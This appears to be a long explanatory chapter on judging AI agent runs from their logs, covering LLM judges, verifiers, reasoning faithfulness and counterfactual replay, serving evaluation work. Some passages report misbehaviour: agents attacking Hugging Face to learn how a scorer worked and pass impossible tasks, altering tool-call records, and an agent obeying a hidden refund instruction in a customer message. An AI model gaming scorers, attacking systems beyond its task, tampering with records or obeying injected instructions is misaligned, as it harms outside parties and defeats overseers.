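4. **Compare in both directions.** Look for each logged action in the outside record, and for each outside event in the log. Settle the exemptions on trial runs, before reading the log in question.
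5. **Check decisive results against the machine.** Agreement between the log and the model traffic shows only what the model was told. Use exit codes, file events or a fresh inspection for what happened.
6. **Write down what each gap affects.** A missing folder listing may leave one question about the invoice run undecidable without affecting the question of who received the email. A gap is not in itself evidence that the agent did something wrong.

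Nobody can do all of this by hand for hundreds of runs, but the comparison in the fourth step can run automatically on every log. For closer reading, Dubois and colleagues suggest picking out runs that hit a limit or returned tool errors, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Reviewers should also read a random sample, because most of SWE-agent's incomplete logs came from runs that ended normally.

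## Judging the run from its record

Once the invoice firm has checked its records, it can judge the run, starting with the checks that take the least effort and give the most certain results. One program tests the goal and protection conditions, and a second tests the process rules against the log and the file events. Then a person or a language model reads the log to judge what the programs don't cover, such as whether the agent's closing message was accurate or whether an odd step was a sensible response to an error.

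This order spares readers the questions that a program can answer exactly. A program can count the remaining files, so nobody should have to judge from a confident closing message whether there are 12. It is still worth reading the record after a program has failed the run, because the program may be wrong. If the firm's own list of invoice dates has a mistyped entry, the firm should find that out before it blames the agent.

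### Two verdicts on one run

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, software that uses language models to judge agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. It gives every run an outcome verdict and a process score. The outcome verdict is yes if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and no otherwise. The process score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agent carried out each part of the task, given what the environment allowed.

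Suppose a user asks an agent to put a product in a shopping cart. The agent finds the right product, but the site requires a login that the user didn't supply, so the agent stops and reports the problem clearly. It gets full marks for process, but the outcome is a failure because the cart is empty. A grader who could give only one verdict would have to either credit the agent for a task it didn't complete or blame it for a login it didn't have.

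The opposite combination occurred in the BizAgentBench payment task, where the agent paid both bills but let the account fall below its $20 minimum. In the typical cases that Rosset and colleagues list, the two verdicts differ only when the environment blocks the agent. A firm with procedures to enforce should therefore check them as separate rules and not expect a general process score to cover them.

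The process score is a simple fraction:

process score = points earned / points available

Both sums include only the criteria that apply. In one example, a user asks what a window seat costs on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price. Its score was 10/13, or 0.77, just below the 0.8 that the researchers require for a pass when they need a yes-or-no verdict. If there had been no direct flights, the price criterion would have been left out of both sums, and the score would have been 9/9.

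The verifier writes its criteria from the task alone, before it reads the run. In early versions, one model call both wrote the criteria and scored the run against them, and it tended to choose criteria that suited what the agent had done. A verifier can also add requirements that the task doesn't contain. One user asked for a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers. An earlier version also required ticket details, an event link and Spotify links, and failed the run with 5 points out of 9. Without those extra requirements, the run earned 5 out of 6 and passed.

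The criteria also shouldn't penalize the same mistake twice. A user wanted the net worth of the member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest last name, and the agent picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for picking the wrong singer, but not again for reporting Timberlake's net worth.

The hardest part is deciding which obstacles to excuse. Rosset and colleagues excuse CAPTCHAs, sold-out products and searches with no matching result. They penalize choosing the wrong product, inventing facts, skipping steps and giving up after one failed attempt. These rules can conflict. An agent that reports a login page and stops gets full credit, but if another shop sold the same product, a judge could say the agent gave up too early.

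People do disagree more about process. When pairs of annotators judged about 100 web runs, their Cohen's kappa was 0.57 for outcome and 0.45 for process. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.)

### Programs, people and language models

A program gives the same verdict every time, but it can check only conditions that its author foresaw. People can recognize an unexpected success, but they are slow and miss details. Language models are cheaper than people and more flexible than programs, so they are attractive as judges if their error rates are acceptable.

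Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, made an early measurement of those error rates. Experts labeled 1,302 runs by web agents on tasks from five benchmarks. The researchers compared the labels with the verdicts of 12 language-model judges and of the benchmarks' own checking programs. They used two measures:

- **Precision** is the share of the runs a judge passed that had really succeeded.
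- **Recall** is the share of the successful runs that the judge passed.

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 3 in 10 of the runs each one passed had failed according to the experts. The checking programs had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall, meaning they rejected more than 4 in 10 of the runs the experts considered successful. One program required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing that name, much as narrow tests reject correct bug fixes.

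These errors distort success rates in opposite directions. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of ordinary websites, the rates were as follows.

| Model behind the agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Checking programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

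The errors also change the ranking. Both the judge and the programs put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, although the experts put it 9 points behind.

The judges often took the agent's word for what had happened. One agent opened a product in the first row of a page but wrote that it was in the second row, and a judge without the screenshots believed it. In another run, the user wanted the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

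More material didn't reliably help. Lù and colleagues gave a judge based on GPT-4o mini the final screenshot, a text outline of the page, both or neither. Its precision was 64.5% with the screenshot alone and 62.1% with both, and they conclude that the extra material distracted it. This is weak evidence that more material worsens verdicts on success, because recall rose from 78.3% to 81.7% at the same time. The evidence is stronger for detecting agents that repeat actions without making progress, since the judge caught 59.1% of those runs when given neither item and 16.8% when given both.

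The same judge was almost useless at detecting side effects, because only about 7% of its warnings were correct, no matter what information it received. This is a good reason to let a program compare the protected files before and after the run.

Those judges used models from 2024 and early 2025. The Universal Verifier runs on GPT-5.2. On 140 runs labeled by Microsoft's own experts, it passed 1% of the failures, compared with 22% for WebJudge and 45% for WebVoyager, two older judges. It also rejected 32% of the successes. Part of the drop in false passes comes from the newer model. When Rosset and colleagues ran the older judges on GPT-5.2, WebJudge passed 7% of the failures and WebVoyager 10%, but WebJudge rejected 57% of the successes and WebVoyager 44%. The researchers developed the verifier by testing it repeatedly on these same runs, so its results there probably overstate its accuracy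 somewhat.

They also report that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This claim is based on 106 further runs and on verdicts that outside annotators gave after reading the verifier's. When the annotators judged without seeing its verdicts, their kappa with the verifier was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators.

After reading the verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes corrected mistakes. One annotator had trusted an agent's search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the filters were right, until the verifier's reasoning identified a cheaper car in the results. But the study can't separate such corrections from cases where the reasoning was merely persuasive. A firm that wants to evaluate a judge should collect people's verdicts before they see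 the judge's.

Experts can also disagree about whether a run succeeded. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had labeled as successes, and rejected 8 of them under the verifier's guidelines. So some of a judge's measured errors are probably disagreements about what counts as success. Clear end conditions would reduce these disagreements.

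### How a judge's errors change the score

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that must read images and then act through tools, for example by working out quantities from product photos and filling a shopping cart. Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged the runs on five criteria, including whether the agent followed instructions and avoided side effects, and a run had to meet all five. To test this judge, three experts independently labeled the same 100 runs, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

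The experts passed 44 runs and the judge passed 34, including two that the experts had failed. The judge therefore did not pass 12 of the runs that the experts passed.

| | Experts: success | Experts: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Judge: fail | 12 | 54 | 66 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The judge's precision is 32/34, or 94%, and its recall is 32/44, or 73%. Its verdicts matched the experts' on 86 runs, but they gave a success rate of 34%, compared with the experts' 44%.

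The size of this shift depends on the agent. Let t be the true success rate, r the judge's recall, and f the share of failures that it passes, here 2/56 or 3.6%. Then

reported rate = r × t + f × (1 − t)

For these runs, that gives 0.73 × 0.44 + 0.036 × 0.56 = 0.34. Anyone who knows r and f can reverse the calculation:

t = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest reported success rate on the benchmark, 48.8%, which the formula corrects to about 65%. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5-4B, had a reported rate of 11.6%, which the formula leaves unchanged because false passes and missed successes cancel out at that level. The judge's errors would therefore have shrunk the gap between the two models from 54 points to 37.

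Ma and colleagues say their reported rates should be read as lower bounds. By this calculation, that is true for most of their models, but the judge would inflate the score of an agent with a true rate below 11.6%. The corrected figures are rough, because two false passes are too few to estimate f precisely and the judge may make different errors with different agents. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since it hardly changed when the researchers used judges from two other model families.

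Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the same judge, with the same r and f, assessed 100 runs by an agent that succeeds only 10% of the time, it would pass about 7 successes and 3 failures. Its precision would be 69%, about the same as the best judge in AgentRewardBench. Precision on one set of runs is therefore a poor guide to precision on another set with a different success rate. Publishing r and f is more useful, and a firm can estimate them by having people label a sample of its own runs.

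### Letting the judge inspect the environment

A judge with only a log may lack the fact it needs, as when the log of the invoice run has no final listing of the folder. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to let the judge check for itself in *AJ-Bench*. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks in web research, files and databases, and office documents. Except for the web research tasks, they replayed the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state so the judge could explore it with tools.

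Each judge's score is its F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). With tools, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5-mini gained less than 2 points on databases but 31 on presentations, probably because a list of clicks shows little about how the slides turned out.

A stronger model can make up for some of the missing access. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them. A score in the 70s is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that passes every run would get an F1 of 67 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures (50% precision and 100% recall).

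The method also needs an environment that someone can restore. Shi and colleagues kept only office tasks that ended in the same state on every replay. A real inbox wouldn't meet that condition, because new messages keep arriving. The invoice firm could instead copy the folder and the sent email as soon as the run stops, and give the judge read-only access to the copy.

### Judging each step

A process verdict depends on what happened at each step, and language models answer some questions about steps much better than others. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals. For every step of a run, people recorded which subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

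The best judge was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The table shows its macro-F1 against the final labels, alongside the score for people. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers.

| Question about a step | GPT-5.6 Sol | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal did it target? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
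| Did it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Each row counts only steps where the judge answered the previous question correctly, so the score for completion leaves out many of the difficult steps. But a simpler measure supports that score, because the judge was right about whether the agent ever completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for people.

The poor result on feasibility matters more for judging decisions, because feasibility separates an agent that met a real obstacle from one that gave up. Even a person can find feasibility unclear, for instance when a menu option may be hidden in a submenu that the agent hasn't opened. But the model's errors were mostly in calling infeasible subgoals feasible. It called subgoals infeasible in 5.1% of cases, while people did so in 15.3%. With reasoning switched off, the model did so in 9.7% of cases, so reasoning made it less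 likely to call a subgoal infeasible. A firm relying on this model as a judge would tend to blame agents for obstacles they couldn't remove.

People took 5 to 20 hours to label one task, while using the model to judge the whole set cost about $250. A sensible compromise is to use the model to identify which subgoals the agent completed and have people review whether the others were feasible.

### A thin record or a weak method

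If a judge performs badly, a better model may help, or the record may lack the evidence. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thin record and a weak method can produce the same low score. Mohammadi's refund test had both problems, since one judge couldn't see the steps it needed and a smaller model saw every step but flagged almost every run.

Separating the two causes requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. *CatchBench* gives the same methods a growing portion of each run, while the runs, labels and scoring stay the same. The methods include simple event counts and neural networks that analyze how the steps depend on one another. Each method ranks runs by how likely they are to fail. Its score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

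| Runs | Scores averaged over four portions | Scores on the finished run |
|---|---|---|
| 376 coding runs from SWE-Gym | 0.534 to 0.818 | 0.319 to 0.850 |
| 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench | 0.541 to 0.645 | 0.490 to 0.665 |

On the coding runs, some methods scored above 0.70, so it looks possible to give a useful warning before a run ends. On the τ-bench runs, no method reached 0.70 even with the finished log, so waiting for more of the log won't fix the problem there. The log may lack the facts that separate success from failure, or all these methods may be bad at using them. To find out which, someone could add fields to the log and rerun the same methods, or ask people to judge the existing logs.

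High scores need the same suspicion. Another part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find permissions that an agent doesn't need from its configuration alone. In one of the six sources, the permission that the agent did need always came first, so a rule based only on order found all 510 unnecessary permissions without a false alarm. Similarly, on the finished coding runs, data about how steps depend on each other seemed to raise the score by 0.147 over a simple measure of run size, but the estimated gain disappeared with a more flexible measure of size.

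### Reading for what the checks miss

Reading a log without a specific question tends to produce anecdotes. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for log analysis, and the first is to decide whether the analysis is about ability, practical usefulness or safety.

How much proof the reader needs depends on the aim. If the aim is to find out whether a coding agent ever deleted a database, a few confirmed cases are enough. The search should miss as little as possible, even if it raises some false alarms, because people can easily check each warning. Estimating a success rate requires more proof because missed cases and false alarms both shift the result, as in the 100 judged runs.

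Kirgis and colleagues tried their principles on the airline tasks in τ-bench. They checked the logs for mistakes by the simulated customer, for conversation quality beyond accuracy, and for failures that would matter to a real airline. They examined pass^5, the chance that an agent completes a task in all five attempts, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made frontier agents' scores too low by nearly 50%.

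Pass^5 is especially sensitive to such faults. Suppose a simulated customer gives wrong information to an agent that makes no mistakes of its own, and this makes 1 run in 10 fail. The agent still succeeds in 90% of single attempts, but its pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The airline tasks also have faults that raise scores. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent can pass 38% of these tasks by doing nothing. Nobody can correct for these faults from the final score alone.

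The logs also contained failures that Kirgis and colleagues believe would probably be catastrophic in real use, and pass^5 does not show them. Their wider collection of published cases includes agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A pass-or-fail score counts these errors the same as harmless failures.

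## Finding out why the agent chose as it did

The invoice firm can judge the renaming script careless without knowing why the agent wrote it. But the firm needs to know the reason to prevent another loss, because the remedy depends on it. If the agent overlooked the repeated number, the firm could tell it to look for duplicates before renaming anything. If the agent noticed the repeat and assumed the script would handle it, that instruction probably wouldn't help much. Explaining how Linux handles renaming, or supplying a tool that doesn't overwrite files, would then be better.

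The mistaken assumption is plausible, since the same Python call raises an error on Windows. An agent that expected an error could leave the same log as one that missed the repeat. But the two should behave differently if someone adds a sentence to the context just before the script.

| Added sentence | If the agent had overlooked the repeat | If it expected an error at a clash |
|---|---|---|
| "Two of these invoices have the number 1047." | It should often add a check | Little should change |
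| "Here, renaming a file to a name in use replaces the existing file." | Hard to predict; it may add a check as a precaution | It should often add a check |

The first sentence makes the better test, but mentioning the repeat suggests that it matters, so even an agent that had already noticed it might become more careful. A large change is therefore weaker evidence that the agent overlooked the repeat than no change would be that it didn't.

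### Written reasoning as evidence

Before testing anything, the firm should read whatever reasoning text the log contains. Suppose the agent wrote, just before the script, that both Brandt invoices have the number 1047 and that Python will stop if a name is taken. That would be good evidence for the second explanation. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text was already part of the model's input when it wrote the script, so it could have influenced the result.

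Some experiments suggest that a model's written reasoning often guides its action. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested small models on log files that might be locked. In some cases, the history stated whether a file was locked and then reversed this once, so the model had to work out the current state. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 17 cases where it was locked and 4 where it was unlocked, which suggests it relied on the outdated statement. When it wrote its own reasoning first, it moved the file in 4 locked cases and 37 unlocked ones. When the researchers supplied reasoning that disagreed with the history, the action appeared to follow the reasoning.

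Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, split the question in two using a poker simulator. Agents almost always carried out the decision they had stated. The action differed from it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The step from the reasoning to the stated decision was less reliable, partly because agents sometimes misapplied their own rules. So "I will rename all 12 files" is a good guide to what the agent did next, but the sentences before it are a poorer guide to why. (Wang could measure this only by having agents put the decision in an explicit tag. Extracting it from free text gave a false mismatch rate of 22% to 26%.)

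The best-known evidence against relying on a model's reasoning comes from experiments with hints. Researchers add a hint to a question, see whether the model uses it, and check whether the model mentions it in its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Chen et al. (2025) in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. According to research by Barez et al., cited in *Verify Before You Commit* (2026), an agent's plans and reasons for using a tool may also be plausible justifications that didn't determine the outcome. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measures another mismatch, in which an agent mentions a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden tool call anyway.

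These findings conflict less than they seem to. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and other work showing that models can keep "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer. Models can answer many hinted questions without writing out any reasoning first, while Qwen3-8B needed its reasoning to work out which files were locked. Comparing 12 invoice numbers probably falls in between.

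If the reasoning mentions the repeated number, the firm can therefore conclude that the agent almost certainly noticed it. The lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that the agent overlooked the number, because models often leave out things that influenced them. A provider may also return only a summary of the reasoning, as OpenAI does for Codex, and a summary can omit a mention that was in the original.

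### Replay with one input changed

The hint experiments work by changing one input and comparing the results, and the firm can do the same with its own agent. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a claim that an agent acted "because of" something in its history needs evidence of this kind. A finished log can show that two things occurred together, but not that one caused the other.

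For the renaming script, the test has five steps:

1. **Restore the recorded point.** Load the exact context the model had just before it wrote the script, with the same model, tools and settings.
2. **Sample without a change.** Let the model continue many times from that point. The recorded script was only one draw from the model's probabilities, so the firm needs to know how often a similar script comes up.
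3. **Change one input.** Add the sentence about the repeated number and leave everything else alone.
4. **Sample again.** Draw the same number of continuations from the changed context, and from another version with an irrelevant sentence of similar length.
5. **Compare.** Count the scripts without a check for names in use, and calculate how uncertain the difference is.

The irrelevant sentence is a control that shows whether any addition would have changed the script. Where the sentence goes also matters. In an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and others, cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly correct a wrong claim when it came from a user, tool or memory than when the same wording came from their own reasoning. The firm should therefore put all its added sentences in the same place, such as the end of the last invoice reading.

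The firm can run this test without the original folder. The choice of script depends only on the context, so the firm can collect the scripts and try each one on a copy of the 12 scans. To find out what the agent does after running the script, the firm needs the folder as it was at that point.

### Fifty continuations of each version

Suppose the firm samples 50 continuations of each version and gets the results below, which are invented for illustration. The last column gives a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate, estimated from the observed count.

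| Version of the context | Scripts without a check | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 38 of 50 | 76% | 63% to 86% |
| Repeated number pointed out | 15 of 50 | 30% | 19% to 44% |
| Renaming rule explained | 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |

For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n continuations, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

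(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Pointing out the repeat lowered the rate by 50 points, with an interval of 33 to 67. The irrelevant sentence hardly changed the rate, so the length of the context isn't a likely explanation. These results fit an agent that usually overlooks the repeat, or at least gives it too little weight.

Explaining the renaming rule lowered the rate by 10 points, but the interval runs from a 7-point rise to a 27-point fall, so the firm can't say whether the explanation helps. It would need roughly 140 continuations of each version for the interval around a 10-point difference to clearly exclude zero. With only 10 of each, even the drop from 80% to 30% would have an interval of 12 to 88 points.

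The agent still wrote a careless script in 30% of cases after being told about the repeat, so overlooking the repeat can't be the only cause. The recorded run may have been one of those cases. Replay estimates what the model tends to do from a given context, which isn't enough to establish what happened in a single run.

### Finding the step that mattered

The firm knew which step to test, but in a longer run it might have to search for it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that keeps the steps before a chosen point as recorded, then repeatedly has the agent choose its action again at that point and continue the run. The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch models.

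In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and the agent obeys. The agent makes that decision one step before the call that issues the refund, so the call only carries it out, even though it looks like the cause of the failure. Redrawing steps can reveal this, but an early step will often appear influential simply because every later decision gets redrawn too. Shah therefore picks the latest step where redrawing still clearly changes how often the run fails, after which the failure is more or less settled.

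Some failures need two mistakes. The invoice agent's false report required both a script that lost a file and a failure to list the folder again. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over the possible combinations of the other steps. In Shah's test case, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn:

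- With both steps redrawn, the run fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time.
- With one bad step kept as recorded and the other redrawn, it fails 30% of the time.
- With both kept, it always fails.

Keeping a bad step therefore adds 21 points if the other bad step is redrawn and 70 points if the other is kept. The average is 45.5 points for each step. Shah's software estimated 44 and 45 points for the two bad steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

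These tests used small artificial systems with known answers, and the software's demonstrations used imitation tools. They show that the calculation works, but not how well it would find the cause of a real agent's failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also object that Shah proposes measuring how often a replayed action matches the recorded one but reports no results.

Replay also takes more computing as the number of events tested grows, as Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) point out in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*. Testing three changes at each of 17 tool calls, with 50 continuations per change, takes 2,550 continuations. They trained a program to predict which events replay would mark as most influential, without running any replays on the new log. On unfamiliar kinds of runs, its top five choices recovered 93% of those events, compared with 73% for a simpler scoring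 method. The firm could use such a program to choose which events to replay when it can't test them all, though it would still need replay to confirm the result.

### Is the restored run the same run?

The simplest alternative to replay is to add the sentence to the original request and run the whole task again. If no invoice is lost this time, that is weak evidence that the sentence fixed the problem, because outcomes can vary between runs even when nothing has changed. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs by teams of agents on web tasks three times each, without changing anything. Of the 162 new runs, 85 failed.

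They also replayed 536 failed runs. Their software restarts the agents and, for each model or tool call, checks that the new request matches the recorded one, then returns the recorded result. It switches to live execution at the step where people had located the failure. The same failure recurred in 80.8% of these replays, compared with 68.0% of complete reruns. A language model judged whether two failures were the same. A check of 72 of its verdicts confirmed five errors, all of them recurrences it had missed.

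The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the software could reuse only two or three steps, and 26 when it could reuse at least nine. Replay helps most in long runs, but it can't control what happens after the switch. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered the original request but refused the replayed one.

Replaying a recorded result also doesn't recreate the effects of the original action. If the software returns "12 renamed" from the log without running the script, the agent reads the same text as before, but the folder still has its old file names. Any later listing of the folder will then contradict the history. The firm has to run the script again in a copy of the folder or restore a snapshot from just after it ran. It should also replace the real mail server with a dummy, or the accountant will receive an email from every continuation.

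A rerun can differ from the original even when the declared settings are the same. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They restored the declared settings, including the seed that determines the program's sequence of random numbers, but only 42 reruns matched the originals in their printed text, database changes and test results. When they reset the random numbers before every interaction, 68 matched.

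Most of the mismatches were in printed text about when a login expired. Without the text comparison, the counts were 66 and 70, a gap of only 4. But ignoring the text would be risky in a replay with a live model, because the model reads it and might respond differently. Liu and Lu reran fixed code and sampled no new decisions, so they couldn't measure that effect.

They also found two restored copies that had passed every check but still behaved differently. Both copies gave the same response to a password reset request but stored different codes in the database, because each had drawn a different random number. In a second test, a shared login still worked in one copy after a logout but failed in the other. The program kept its list of cancelled logins in memory, so comparing the databases couldn't reveal the difference.

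Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar gap in a test with tools that fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored them and continued with a fixed program in place of a model. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The snapshots had left out how far the program had got in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed all the differences. Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because five copies of each state agreed every time. Checking only the outcome would have missed it too, because the final grade was the same in every case.

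| Work | What replay needed beyond a log of actions and results |
|---|---|
| Shah | The exact input at each step, including instructions and tool descriptions; every random input; the model's full output |
| Luan and colleagues | The starting state, code and settings; every model request and response; the order of events across agents; a way to reset or restore outside services |
| Liu and Lu | The random numbers in use at each interaction; the simulated clock, which they kept fixed; login details held only in memory |
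| Pakhomov and Nijkamp | The position in the sequence of random numbers; a run from the original to compare with the restored copy |

The model is the hardest part to restore. Shah traces the variation that remains at temperature zero to how a provider's server groups requests and rounds numbers. For a test like the firm's, the restored agent only has to choose each action about as often as the original would have, even if its continuations don't match the original word for word. The firm can't check this if the provider has since changed or withdrawn the model, so it should run the test soon after the failure.

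### Dependence on inputs, not intention

If the invented results were real, the firm could say that the agent's choice of script depended on whether the context pointed out the repeated number, but not whether the agent meant to lose an invoice. An effect is also relative to the change someone chose to make, as Cha and colleagues note about their own measure. The firm tested two sentences, and a third might have had a larger effect.

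For example, the agent might have thought the second Brandt invoice was a copy it could discard. Telling it that two invoices share a number wouldn't rule this out, but adding that they record separate sales would test this explanation. Each new change can eliminate an explanation, though there will always be others that nobody has tested.

The changed history also has to be possible. Suppose the firm wants to know why the agent reported success. It could fairly test this by changing the script's output to "12 renamed; 11 files in folder", because the folder holds 11 files. If it changed the output to say that all 12 files survive, any agent that checked the folder would find a contradiction, and its response would reveal little about the original decision.

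An intention usually holds across many situations. If an agent wrote careless scripts only when its context suggested that nobody would count the files, that pattern would be much more worrying than a constant error rate. It would still show only how the agent's choices depend on its inputs, but it is probably the closest thing to evidence of a motive that replay can provide.

### Judging motive in a real incident

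In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was running them through a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish, among other things, why the agents did it. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

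Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the automated scorer worked, more than to steal answers. The agents' reasoning and messages both support this. Agents also discussed joining the attack while recognizing that it was outside their assigned task, so they probably had not misunderstood the task.

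The word "seemed" is appropriate because most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained tool calls that agents had altered as small experiments. METR found no large-scale alteration but couldn't rule it out. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning text, so that text is probably less suspect, although it may not fully explain why they acted as they did.

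There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis and pick out a small number of passages for them to inspect. The AI agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attacking agents, and METR couldn't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

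After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the internal model behind the other 95%, so the investigators couldn't return it to the point where an agent joined the attack, tell it how the scorer worked, and see whether it still joined. METR's conclusion about motive is a careful interpretation of unusually rich records, but it remains untested by replay.
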